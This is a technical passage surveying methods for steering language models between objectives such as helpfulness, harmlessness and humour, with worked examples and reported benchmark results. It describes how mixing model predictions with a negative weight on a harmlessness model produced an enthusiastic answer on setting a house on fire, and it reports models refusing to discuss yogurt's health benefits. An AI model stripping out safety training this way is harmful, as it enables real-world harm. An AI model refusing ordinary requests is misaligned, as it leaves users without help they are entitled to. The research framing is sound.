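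For a new user who takes K adaptation steps with S examples per step, the limit on the expected gap to the best result has the form

(1 − c)ᴷ × (gap at the starting point) + C/S

where c and C are constants. The first part shrinks with every step, and the second comes from the noise in a small sample. If each step closed a tenth of the gap, three steps would leave 73 per cent of it, so a good starting point would matter a great deal.

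This formula assumes 20 new examples at every step, but the experiments reused the same 20 throughout. It also leaves out features of AdamW, the training algorithm the researchers used, such as its running average of past gradients. The same objective must also remain the bottleneck during adaptation, a condition that is hard to meet near the target, where all the weighted losses are supposed to be equal. The theorem also requires the new user to have the same loss functions as the rest of the group and differ only in weights, so it doesn't cover a user whose data also differ.

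## One model that takes the weights as input

A preference-conditioned model takes a user's preference weights as an input, so users can change them at any time without the further training that APO requires. All users still share the same parameters, but this erases their preferences only when the model's input doesn't show whose weights apply.

To train such a model, developers draw a set of weights w at random for each example and give it to the model along with the usual input. They then score the output by the weighted sum that uses the same w. Training maximises the average of

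w₁J₁(θ, w) + … + wₘJₘ(θ, w)

over all the weights drawn, where Jⱼ(θ, w) is the model's average reward on objective j when it receives w. Because the rewards can change with w, the users' weights no longer average out as they do in an ordinary shared model.

In the earlier example with losses x² and (x − 1)², suppose the model calculates x = a + bw, where w is the user's weight on the first loss. Training on varied weights leads to a = 1 and b = −1, so each user gets x = 1 − w, which is their own best value. Every user's excess loss is zero, even though they all share the same a and b.

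A model can also receive the weights and ignore them, as when b = 0. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) prove in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that such a model does best by optimising for the average of the weights drawn, which brings back the single compromise. Developers therefore have to make sure the model responds to the weights.

### Telling an ordinary language model what to balance

The simplest approach is to describe the trade-off in the prompt and hope that an ordinary language model follows it. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for rewriting texts. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so every text was a point in a four-dimensional "goal space". Each request specified a new point that differed from the original in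 three of the attributes. The prompts expressed the size of each change in words, such as "slightly" or "much", rather than as numerical weights.

The steering error is the distance between the requested position and the rewritten text's actual position. Chang and colleagues split it into miscalibration and side effects. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the change requested. Side effects are movement at right angles to that direction, as a share of the total movement.

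For example, suppose a text has a reading difficulty and a formality of 0.3, and a user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. If the model returns a text with 0.6 on both, the steering error is 0.32. The difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested change of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.25. The formality changed by 0.3 out of a total movement of 0.42, so the side effect is 0.71.

Side effects of about that size were typical. Across 2,048 requests, Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, had a median side effect of 0.72 and a median steering error of 0.45. Picking the attributes at random would have given an error of 0.77. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. Median miscalibration was 0.46 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.67 for one with 8 billion.

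Some of these side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing, where difficult texts tend to be formal. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to make a text harder to read, it usually made the text more formal too. The steering error was 0.40 when they asked for difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.54 when they asked for opposite directions. A user who wants an unusual combination therefore gets less control than a user who wants a common one.

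More detailed prompts improved calibration, but the side effects remained severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the closest one worked better. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached a steering error of 0.40, lower than any model's error with one attempt. But each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.03, and the method requires a way to measure every attribute the user cares about.

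Chang and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama with reinforcement learning, using only reading difficulty and formality. The average steering error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, which was lower than the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Average side effects barely changed, going from 0.15 to 0.16. The untrained model had kept side effects low partly by copying the original text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases, which the trained model never did.

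The models in this study date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but newer research still finds limits. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that control gets worse as the requested behaviour becomes more specific, although it tested only one attribute at a time. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) reports that when system prompts (the standing instructions that set a model's role) conflict with the helpful, harmless style a model learned in training, the model often keeps that style.

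Lee and colleagues tested numerical weights in prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" on a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. Changing the percentages barely changed its answers. A copy trained to follow such percentages covered a range of trade-offs four to five times as wide, even on a pair of objectives absent from its training. It had apparently learned to use the percentages in general, not just for one pair.

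### Generating part of the model from the weights

A more direct way to make a model depend on the weights is to calculate some of its parameters from them. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network, can do this. *PraFFL* (Ye, Kou and Tang, 2025) uses one in federated learning to let users choose a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It measures unfairness as the difference between the rate of positive predictions for one group, such as women, and the overall rate.

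Each client's model has two parts. The first turns the raw data into a more useful form and is the same for all clients. The second makes the prediction, and a hypernetwork on the client's own device generates it from the weights. In each round:

1. The server sends the first part to the participating clients.
2. Each client trains the first part for accuracy, while the second part stays fixed at the version for equal weights.
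3. The client then freezes the first part, draws 64 sets of weights at random and trains its hypernetwork to generate a good second part for each of them.
4. The client sends back only the first part, and the server averages the copies.

The server never receives the hypernetworks or anyone's weights. After training, a user can enter any weights and immediately get a matching model. This is useful when one client has many users, such as a video platform where some people want the most relevant recommendations and others want the least biased.

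PraFFL minimises the larger of L₁/λ₁ and L₂/λ₂ instead of a weighted sum, where L₁ and L₂ are the losses and λ₁ and λ₂ are numbers that the user enters. This rule can reach trade-offs in a dent in the Pareto front, which a weighted sum can't. It also reverses the usual meaning of the numbers, because a larger λ allows a larger loss on that objective.

Ye and colleagues compared PraFFL with five federated methods for training fair models. PraFFL had the largest hypervolume on all four datasets. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, it scored 0.77, against 0.70 for the best competitor. The comparison favours PraFFL, because the researchers evaluated it with 1,001 settings, whereas each competitor had been trained for one. Training PraFFL also took longer. Three runs on Adult, the largest dataset, took 4,593 minutes, compared with 1,080 to 2,930 for the other methods. A developer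 who needs only one trade-off gains little from the longer training, but the other methods would need a new training run for each additional trade-off.

PraFFL also worked better for some weights than for others. When clients on COMPAS spent half of their local training on the first part of the model, the results were more accurate and fairer overall, but no setting produced a model with an error rate between 0.43 and 0.48, a large gap in the middle of the range. Ye and colleagues attribute the gap to too little training of the hypernetwork, which left it poorly fitted for some weights.

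### Drawing weights where they help most

PraFFL draws weights uniformly for every client, but the clients have different data and therefore different Pareto fronts. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Ye and Tang, 2025) lets each client adjust how it draws them. Its method, HetPFL, calculates how much the outcome for a set of weights adds to the client's hypervolume, and the client then draws more often from regions where it adds a lot. After the last round, the server also learns to combine the clients' hypernetworks, giving each one a share that depends on the weights a user enters. This step requires clients to send the server their hypernetworks and processed versions of their data, so they give up some of the privacy that PraFFL offers.

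HetPFL had a larger average hypervolume than PraFFL on the clients' own data in all four datasets, but the gains were small. It scored 0.830 against 0.800 on artificial data, for example, and 0.904 against 0.901 on a bank's marketing records. On the clients' combined data, it did much better than PraFFL in two of the datasets, scoring 0.827 against 0.716 on the artificial data and 0.846 against 0.750 on Adult.

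On COMPAS, the front had two separate segments. HetPFL's sampling concentrated on the ends and neglected the middle, where PraFFL did better. HetPFL still had the larger hypervolume (0.626 against 0.613). A method that draws weights to increase hypervolume can therefore improve its score while giving users with moderate preferences a worse model.

### Target rewards in the prompt

A large language model has too many parameters for a hypernetwork to generate them all, so most methods for these models put the user's wishes in the prompt and train the model to follow them. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, avoid reinforcement learning altogether. Their method (RiC) starts from existing responses and adds labels that show how good each one is:

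1. Reward models score every response in a dataset on every objective. The developers write these scores into the prompt and train the language model to reproduce the response. It learns, for instance, what kind of answer goes with a helpfulness score of 1.2 and a harmlessness score of −0.4.
2. Few responses in the dataset score well on several objectives at once, so the model generates more. The developers request the highest score on all objectives but one and a random score on the last. They discard responses that fall below a threshold on every objective and train the model on the rest, together with some of the original data.
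3. When a user enters weights, a formula turns them into target scores, which go into the prompt.

With N objectives, the researchers' formula sets the target to the highest score for any objective with a weight of at least 1/N. For a smaller weight w, the target is N × w of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Suppose two objectives have scores from −2 to 2. Equal weights give targets of 2.0 and 2.0, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 2.0 and −0.4. A user who moves from equal weights to 0.8 and 0.2 therefore lowers the second target without raising the first. Placing each target w of the way up the range would give 1.2 and −1.2, but Yang, Pan and colleagues say that this usually misses the Pareto front.

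They report that RiC needed about 10 per cent of the GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) that reinforcement learning needs to train separate models for different weights. However, the model learns only which answers go with which scores, and its training doesn't directly reward it for reaching a better trade-off. The target scores can also be impossible to meet. If two conflicting objectives are both set to the maximum, the model has to fall short on at least one.

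### Weights in the prompt with reinforcement learning

He and colleagues put the weights themselves in the prompt and train the model with reinforcement learning. For a user with weights p, their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), maximises

c₁ (p₁J₁ + … + pₘJₘ) − c₂ max(0, D − φ)

The first part is the usual weighted sum, with one reinforcement-learning goal Jⱼ for each reward. In the second part, D is the mean squared difference between the model's average rewards and the weights, and φ is the difference that developers will tolerate. If a user enters 0.8 and 0.2, this part pulls the average rewards towards 0.8 and 0.2. c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and sum to 1, and the algorithm recalculates them during training in the same way as MGDA. It uses an approximation that needs little computation and avoids a separate gradient for each objective, so He and colleagues could train a 7-billion-parameter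 model on a single graphics processor.

The second part stops the model from going to an extreme. He and colleagues show this with a small game in which a character can fish or gather wood. Nine models trained on different weighted sums mostly concentrated on one activity, whereas a single MOC model stayed close to the mix that each set of weights specified. The second part can also hold a reward down, because any excess over the target counts as an error, such as when the target is 0.8 and the model's reward is 1.5. He and colleagues accept this because, in their view, control means giving users what they asked for rather than the highest possible reward.

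MOC was trained on eleven sets of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, and compared with three other methods. The table shows averages over two pairs of objectives: humour with helpfulness, and harmlessness with helpfulness.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Hypervolume | Average distance between trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 12.2 | 1.52 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.85 | 8.0 | 1.31 |
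| Separate models for five sets of weights | 1.00 | 7.9 | 1.08 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.98 | 7.5 | 1.01 |

MOC clearly beats RiC on rank order, but the separate models match MOC and Rewarded Soups comes close. MOC's hypervolume and the wider spread of its outcomes are better evidence for it.

Even a perfect tau doesn't prove that users have fine control. Suppose the reward for humour over eleven settings rises from 0.00 to 0.09 in steps of 0.01, then jumps to 2.00. Tau is 1.00, but ten of the eleven settings give almost the same humour. The rewards are also averages over many prompts, so a small change in the weights may not affect a particular answer.

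The way He and colleagues calculate tau hides another kind of error. They describe each outcome by its direction from a fixed point, which reflects the balance between the two rewards. If a user raises the weight on humour, and the humour reward falls from 1.0 to 0.9 while the helpfulness reward falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the balance has shifted towards humour. With zero as the fixed point, this counts as the right order, although the user asked for more humour and got less. De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend calculating a separate correlation for each objective, which would detect this error.

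MOC also handled weights that weren't among the eleven it was trained on. In four random sets of new weights, its outcomes beat RiC's in most cases and still followed the order of the weights. These new weights all lay between training weights, so the test shows that MOC can interpolate within an evenly spaced grid.

### The weights a model trains on

Eleven evenly spaced weight settings cover the range well when there are only two objectives. The number of combinations grows quickly as objectives are added, so developers usually draw weights at random. The distribution they draw from then determines which users the model serves well.

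Panacea, a 2024 method, is an example of a fixed choice. As Lee and colleagues describe it, Panacea builds the user's weights into adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Each adapter is a sum of simple components, and the user's weights set the strengths of some of them. Raising the weight on helpfulness therefore strengthens the helpfulness component in every layer that has an adapter. During training, Panacea draws these weights uniformly, with extra draws at the extremes where one objective has all the weight, and maximises the average weighted reward.

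A model trained to maximise an average score can serve users with unusual weights poorly. Suppose 10 per cent of the weights drawn in training are hard to serve. A change that lowers the score by 1 for those weights and raises it by 1 for the other 90 per cent raises the average by 0.8, so training will make that change.

Lee and colleagues tested several fixed choices using the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random weights that sum to 1. Its parameters α control where the weights tend to fall. With two objectives and α = (5, 5), the first weight falls between 0.2 and 0.8 about 96 per cent of the time. With α = (1, 1), all pairs of weights are equally likely, and with α = (0.5, 0.5), the first weight falls outside that range about 59 per cent of the time.

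Of the three ways of drawing weights, drawing them near the centre worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness. It worked worst for humour and helpfulness, where the Pareto front collapsed and different weights led to similar outcomes. Drawing weights near the edges restored the front. No fixed choice worked well for both pairs, and developers can't tell in advance which one a new pair needs.

The example with x² and (x − 1)² suggests why drawing weights near the centre is risky. A model that ignores the weights has an average excess loss equal to the variance of the weights. This is 0.023 when α = (5, 5) and 0.125 when α = (0.5, 0.5), so learning to use the weights reduces the loss less than a fifth as much when they are drawn near the centre. If every weight drawn is 0.5, a model that calculates x = w has no excess loss in training, but it gives users with any other weights the reverse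 of what they want.

### Training on the worst-served weights

Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution as the model learns. Its goal is

maximise over θ the minimum over α of the average of w₁J₁(θ, w) + … + wₘJₘ(θ, w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(α)

The model's parameters θ are set to make the score high, while α moves towards weights for which the score is low. One cycle of training goes as follows:

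1. The algorithm draws a few sets of weights from the current distribution. The model answers a prompt for each, and the reward models score the answers.
2. The algorithm changes α so that weights with low scores become more likely. To stop an objective with large numbers from dominating, it compares each reward with the others in the same batch.
3. It draws new weights from the changed distribution, writes them into prompts as percentages, and trains the model with reinforcement learning on the matching weighted sums.

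MAESTRO looks for a whole distribution of difficult weights because the single worst set could jump about from one cycle to the next.

As with FedFew, however, the worst score doesn't always show where more training would help. In the quadratic example, an algorithm that trains on the weights with the highest loss would keep choosing w = 0.5, even if the model were already perfect. Excess loss would be a better guide, but calculating it requires the best achievable loss for each set of weights, which developers usually don't know.

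MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives. Lee and colleagues also compared it with other methods on BeaverTails, a dataset with many harmful questions. They used Llama-2-7B throughout and repeated the evaluation with five random seeds. The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness. Bone Soups, like Rewarded Soups, mixes separately trained models.

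| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Score for the worst-served weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 0.76 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 0.02 |

MAESTRO also led on humour and helpfulness, with a hypervolume of 8.87 against 6.98 for the runner-up, Bone Soups. Panacea's results are less certain than the others because Lee and colleagues had no runnable code for it and had to rebuild it themselves. They didn't include MOC, and its hypervolumes come from a different set-up, so we can't use them to tell whether MOC or MAESTRO is better.

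Training eleven separate models, one for each set of weights in the test, took 101.94 GPU hours. That is about 9.3 GPU hours per model, roughly the same as MAESTRO. MAESTRO therefore saves no training time for a developer who needs a single trade-off, but it needs no further training for additional users. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's front was at least as good as that of the eleven models.

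The trained model's answers changed to match the weights. The researchers asked it which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

### Where the trained models fall short

MAESTRO's measures don't include a rank correlation, so they don't show how precisely its outcomes follow the weights. There are also signs that the model only partly learned to respond to the weights. Lee and colleagues calculated how much weaker the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model should be for a model that ignores the weights it is given. Applying this correction improved MAESTRO's results, but the same runs also allowed the model to drift further overall, which may explain some of the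 improvement.

The starting model matters too. MO-ODPO, a method from 2025, also writes weights into the prompt. The model generates two answers and is trained to prefer the one with the higher weighted score. If both answers strike a similar balance, changing the weights rarely changes which one wins, so the model has little to learn from. When Lee and colleagues tried it on Llama-2-7B, different weights gave nearly the same outcomes even after four passes through the data. MO-ODPO's developers had reported a wide range of trade-offs with a larger model and longer training.

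Some of the differences between methods depend on which reward models do the scoring. Lee and colleagues rescored each method's existing answers with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but RiC's front fell well behind those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. RiC learns to match the scores of particular reward models, and Lee and colleagues suggest that it had learned patterns specific to those models rather than the objectives behind them.

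The new scores also revealed a fault in every method on another dataset, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless conversations. With a high weight on harmlessness, the trained models refused even to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model scored such refusals highly, while the new one scored them low.

Sometimes changing the weights has little effect because the objectives hardly conflict. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality and another for faithfulness to the post. With one choice of quality reward, the model gave nearly identical summaries for all weights. Even separate models for each set of weights differed only slightly, so users had little to control. On the assistant tasks, by contrast, the rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness ranked about three-quarters of answer pairs in opposite orders.

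## Mixing models trained for single objectives

Instead of training one model on many sets of weights, developers can train one model per objective and combine them once a user states their weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced a simple version:

1. Developers make several copies of one starting model and fine-tune each copy on a single objective's reward. This produces specialists, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
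2. A user states weights w₁, …, wₘ.
3. The system averages the specialists' parameters in those proportions, θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ, and the user gets the result.

The mixture costs no more to run than one specialist, and a user who changes their weights needs only a new average.

Federated averaging also takes a weighted average of model parameters, but it gives every user the same result. Mixing single-objective models uses each user's own weights instead. If a parameter is 2.0 in the helpfulness model and 4.0 in the caution model, a user who weights helpfulness at 0.75 and caution at 0.25 gets 2.5, and a user with the opposite weights gets 3.5.

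With the losses x² and (x − 1)², the specialists sit at 0 and 1. A user who puts weight w on the first loss gets w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − w, which is their best value. This match depends on the two losses having the same curvature. If the second loss is 4(x − 1)², a user with equal weights still gets 0.5, but their best value is 0.8, which requires mixing the specialists with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Rame and colleagues therefore suggest also trying several mixtures on test examples and keeping the one that scores best by the user's weights.

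They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, comparing mixtures made from two training runs with models trained separately for each set of weights. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. The mixtures did slightly worse on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340 for the separate models) and slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

### When averaging parameters works

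Neural networks multiply many of their parameters together, so averaging the parameters of two good models can produce a bad one. Suppose a model's output is the product of two parameters. One specialist has 2 and 3, and another has −2 and −3, so both output 6. Averaging their parameters gives 0 and 0, so the averaged model outputs 0.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) produced this failure in a real model in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They took two specialist models for answering questions and reversed the signs of two sets of parameters in the last two layers of one. The model multiplies these sets together, so the two reversals cancelled out and the specialist behaved as before, but its mixtures with the other specialist became noticeably worse.

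Specialists fine-tuned from the same starting model usually stay close enough to each other to avoid this problem. Rame and colleagues state the condition they rely on, called linear mode connectivity, as follows. For every objective k and all weights,

Rₖ(w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ) ≥ w₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + wₘRₖ(θₘ)

where Rₖ(θ) is the reward that model θ earns on objective k. If two specialists score 1.0 and 0.2 on helpfulness, for example, their equal mixture must score at least 0.6. The condition held in Rame and colleagues' experiments, but they note that it fails for models trained from scratch and that nobody has a full theoretical explanation for it.

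Later studies show where it breaks down:

- **Different starting points.** *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested ways of merging models that make decisions in a single pass. Adding a specialist's changes to a model trained from another random seed failed.
- **Large changes.** *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) added several specialists' changes to a starting model. At 0.75 of their full size, the combined rewards explained 94 per cent of the variation in the merged model's behaviour. At 1.5 times their size, they explained 56 per cent.
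- **Different measures.** *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) mixed a starting model with its fine-tuned version. The mixtures met the condition for predicting people's preferences but not for understanding images.

Most of the language-model experiments train adapters rather than whole models, and *OrthAlign* (2025) cites evidence that separately trained adapters line up less well.

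Even when mixing works, the model's behaviour may not change steadily with the weights. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) mixed models that answer directly with models that reason at length first, and found that the shift between the two styles was not linear in the mixing weight. A user could change the weights a lot with little effect and then see a sudden shift.

### Mixing predictions instead of parameters

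Shi and colleagues avoid averaging parameters altogether. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), runs all the specialists and combines their predictions. By the earlier formula for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, a specialist trained perfectly on reward rⱼ gives response y a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(rⱼ(x, y)/β). Raising each specialist's probability to the power of the user's weight and multiplying the results gives

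π₁(y|x)^w₁ × … × πₘ(y|x)^wₘ ∝ π₀(y|x) exp((w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₘrₘ(x, y))/β)

The right-hand side is the best model for the user's own weighted sum, so perfect specialists would give every user a perfect model without further training. Shi and colleagues prove that parameter averaging doesn't guarantee this, because even with perfect specialists, the best model for a user's weights may not be among the possible parameter mixtures.

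A system can't compare all possible responses, so MOD applies the rule to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks the token s with the highest value of

π₁(s|x, y)^w₁ × … × πₘ(s|x, y)^wₘ

where y is now the text written so far. Suppose a helpfulness specialist gives "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a caution specialist gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights, the products are 0.24, 0.35 and 0.22, so the answer begins with "Maybe". With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, they are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.14, and it begins with "Yes". Choosing token by token is only an approximation, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it can make responses worse.

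MOD runs every specialist for every token, so with three objectives it needs about three times the computation of a single model. Using adapters on one shared model as the specialists saves memory, but not computation. However, MOD can combine models of different sizes and designs, as long as they use the same set of tokens.

MOD also accepts negative weights, which creates a safety risk. Shi and colleagues gave a model trained for harmlessness a weight of −4 and a model trained for helpfulness a weight of 5. The combination produced an enthusiastic answer to a question about how to set fire to a house. Anyone with access to both models could therefore get a harmful model without training one. Averaging the two models' parameters with the same weights produced only a repeated word.

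### Training specialists on mixtures

Parameter mixtures can also miss the Pareto front when they meet the connectivity condition, as an example from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, shows. Written as losses, the two objectives are

(x − 1)² + (y − 1)² and (x − 3)² + 4(y + 1)²

The specialists sit at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so a user with equal weights gets (2, 0), where the losses are 2 and 5. These meet the condition, which only requires losses no higher than 4 and 10. Yet the best model for weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has lower losses on both objectives, 1.96 and 4.13. No other mixture of these two specialists is on the front either, whatever the proportions.

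Xie and colleagues' solution is to train each specialist on a mixture of the objectives that favours one of them. Specialist i puts a weight b, between 0.5 and 1, on objective i and divides the rest equally among the others. Its training weights form column i of a table B. For a user with weights w, the method finds the coefficients c that reproduce those weights and uses them to average the specialists:

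c = B⁻¹w, θ = c₁θ₁ + … + cₘθₘ

With two objectives, c₁ = (w₁ − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1) and c₂ = 1 − c₁. If b = 0.6, a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gets the first specialist unchanged. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gets coefficients of 2 and −1, which move the mixture past the first specialist, away from the second.

In the example, the two methods give users these excess losses when b = 0.6:

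| User's weights | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Bone Soups is much better for users with moderate weights and much worse for a user who cares about only one objective. Real models trained for a single objective serve that user less reliably than this example suggests, because training on one reward can be unstable. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, a model trained only for factuality drifted quickly from its starting point, and training had to stop early. Models trained on a mixture of rewards ended up more factual.

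Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, with eleven sets of weights for each pair of objectives. The hypervolumes were:

| Objectives | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Rewards-in-Context | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and human preference (summaries) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.12 |

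Rewards-in-Context had the largest hypervolume on summaries, but its eleven settings produced only six distinct trade-offs, while each of the other methods produced eleven. All the scores came from reward models, and Xie and colleagues did no human evaluation.

Both parts of Bone Soups seem to matter. When Xie and colleagues averaged the new specialists directly by the users' weights on question answering, the results were worse than those of Rewarded Soups on one pair of objectives and only slightly better on the other two. The exact training mixtures matter less, since all eight randomly chosen sets beat Rewarded Soups on every pair.

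Bone Soups has a further step that moves the finished mixture away from the starting model. Lee and colleagues left this step out of their comparison with MAESTRO because the published code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. Without this step, Bone Soups still reached a hypervolume of 1.47 on summaries, compared with 1.48 for MAESTRO and 0.92 for Rewarded Soups.

### More than two objectives

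Shi and colleagues compared MOD with Rewarded Soups on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, using ten sets of mixed weights. MOD had the higher weighted score for seven of them, and led by 12.8 per cent at equal weights. Rewarded Soups scored higher for the other three, mostly where helpfulness had a large weight.

However, the specialists' own scores make both methods look weaker. The last column of this table shows the score of whichever specialist would suit the user best if used alone:

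| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humour) | Rewarded Soups | MOD | Best specialist alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.66 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |

A single specialist beat both methods in all ten settings. The connectivity condition also failed. At equal weights, it required the parameter mixture to score at least 0.31 on harmlessness and 0.60 on humour, but the mixture scored 0.22 and 0.46. The mixtures still offered trade-offs that no specialist could. For example, the humour specialist scored −0.11 on helpfulness, while the equal-weight parameter mixture scored 0.49. A user who wants some of each quality might prefer the mixture, even though its weighted sum is lower.

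Mixing did better in a test with specialist models for helpfulness, complexity and length. MOD at equal weights averaged 59.5 over five qualities, compared with 59.0 for the best specialist and 57.8 for Rewarded Soups.

Shi and colleagues also used MOD to combine a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other for general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test, higher than the coding model's 41.7, and produced far less toxic text. With equal weights, it scored 22.0 on coding, lower than any of the three models alone.

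Rame and colleagues trained five image-captioning models, each on a different measure of caption quality, and averaged them equally. The averaged model beat the starting model on every measure except the one the starting model had been trained on. But all five measures compare captions with human-written ones, so they probably conflict less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

In a stricter test, *Altair-Nidhogg* checked whether a merged model kept the specialists' gains without losing general accuracy. Under a rule set before the results were known, averages of two, three and four specialists all worked only partly, and none of the nine merging recipes worked fully.

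On question answering with three objectives, Xie and colleagues found that Bone Soups dominated models trained separately for each set of weights, which in turn dominated Rewarded Soups. Lee and colleagues tested harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and found that MAESTRO covered a wider range of trade-offs than either kind of soup. They attribute such differences to MAESTRO's direct training on intermediate weights, whereas the soups produce most of their trade-offs with a formula that training has not optimised.

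## What personalisation costs and when sharing serves users better

A model fitted to one user's weights learns mainly from that user's data. If the user has little data, the model can be further from what they want than a compromise model trained on everyone's data. Whether personalisation helps therefore depends on how much users' weights differ, how much data each user has and what the users share.

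### The example with limited data

The earlier example with losses x² and (x − 1)² assumed that users could find their own best x exactly. Suppose instead that each user's data shift both minima by an error eᵢ, from 0 and 1 to eᵢ and 1 + eᵢ. The errors are independent, with mean zero and an illustrative variance σ² of 0.16. The three users' best values bᵢ are still 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and their variance V is 0.107.

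The table compares four ways of training n users' models. A bar marks an average over the users.

| Training | User i's model | Mean excess loss | With three users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | bᵢ + eᵢ | σ² | 0.160 |
| One averaged model | b̄ + ē | V + σ²/n | 0.160 |
| Half-and-half blend of these two | (bᵢ + eᵢ + b̄ + ē)/2 | V/4 + σ²/4 + 3σ²/(4n) | 0.107 |
| Pooled objectives, own weights | bᵢ + ē | σ²/n | 0.053 |

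Averaging the models cuts the noise to a third but adds the variance of the weights, and here the two effects cancel out. The blend gets part of the noise reduction and adds only part of the variance. In the last row, the users pool only what they have learned about where the two minima are, and each user then applies their own weights, so they get the full noise reduction with none of the added variance.

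Training a separate model for each user gives each of them an excess loss of 0.16. The averaged model has the same average excess loss but spreads it unevenly, with 0.053 for the middle user and 0.213 for each of the other two. The blend gives the middle user 0.08 and the others 0.12 each, so all three do better than with separate models.

More data make sharing less attractive. Four times as many examples would typically cut σ² to a quarter, and a quarter as many would make it four times as large:

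| σ² | Alone | Averaged | Best blend | Pooled objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.107 | 0.053 |
| 0.64 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.213 |

The best blend takes 20 per cent of its value from the averaged model in the first row, 50 per cent in the second and 80 per cent in the third. Blending also makes the model respond less to changes in a user's weights, which the excess loss doesn't measure. In a large group, when a user changes their weights and retrains, a half-and-half blend moves only about half as far as they asked, and an 80 per cent blend about a fifth as far. With pooled objectives, the model moves the full distance they asked for.

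### Pooling the objectives but not the weights

Users can pool knowledge of the objectives while keeping separate weights, but the objectives must be the same for everyone. If the three users' true minima also differed, with a variance of 0.107, pooling would raise the mean excess loss back to 0.16, no better than training alone.

Developers must also be able to learn the objectives separately. For language models, they can do this by training one reward model per objective and applying the user's weights afterwards. In Yang, Liu and colleagues' federated learning method, clients send the server one update per objective, which gives it the necessary information, but the server then merges the updates into a single model.

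When nobody has labelled the objectives, differences between users can help reveal them. Suppose one user weights two objectives at 0.9 and 0.1 and gives a response a total score of 8.2, while a user with the opposite weights gives it 1.8. The separate scores must then be 9 and 1. Two users with identical weights would give the same total, which is not enough to work out the separate scores. Park and colleagues rely on a similar condition when they learn shared features from many raters, since their proof requires the raters' personal numbers to be spread out in every direction. Diversity among users therefore makes the shared features easier to learn, although it makes an averaged model worse.

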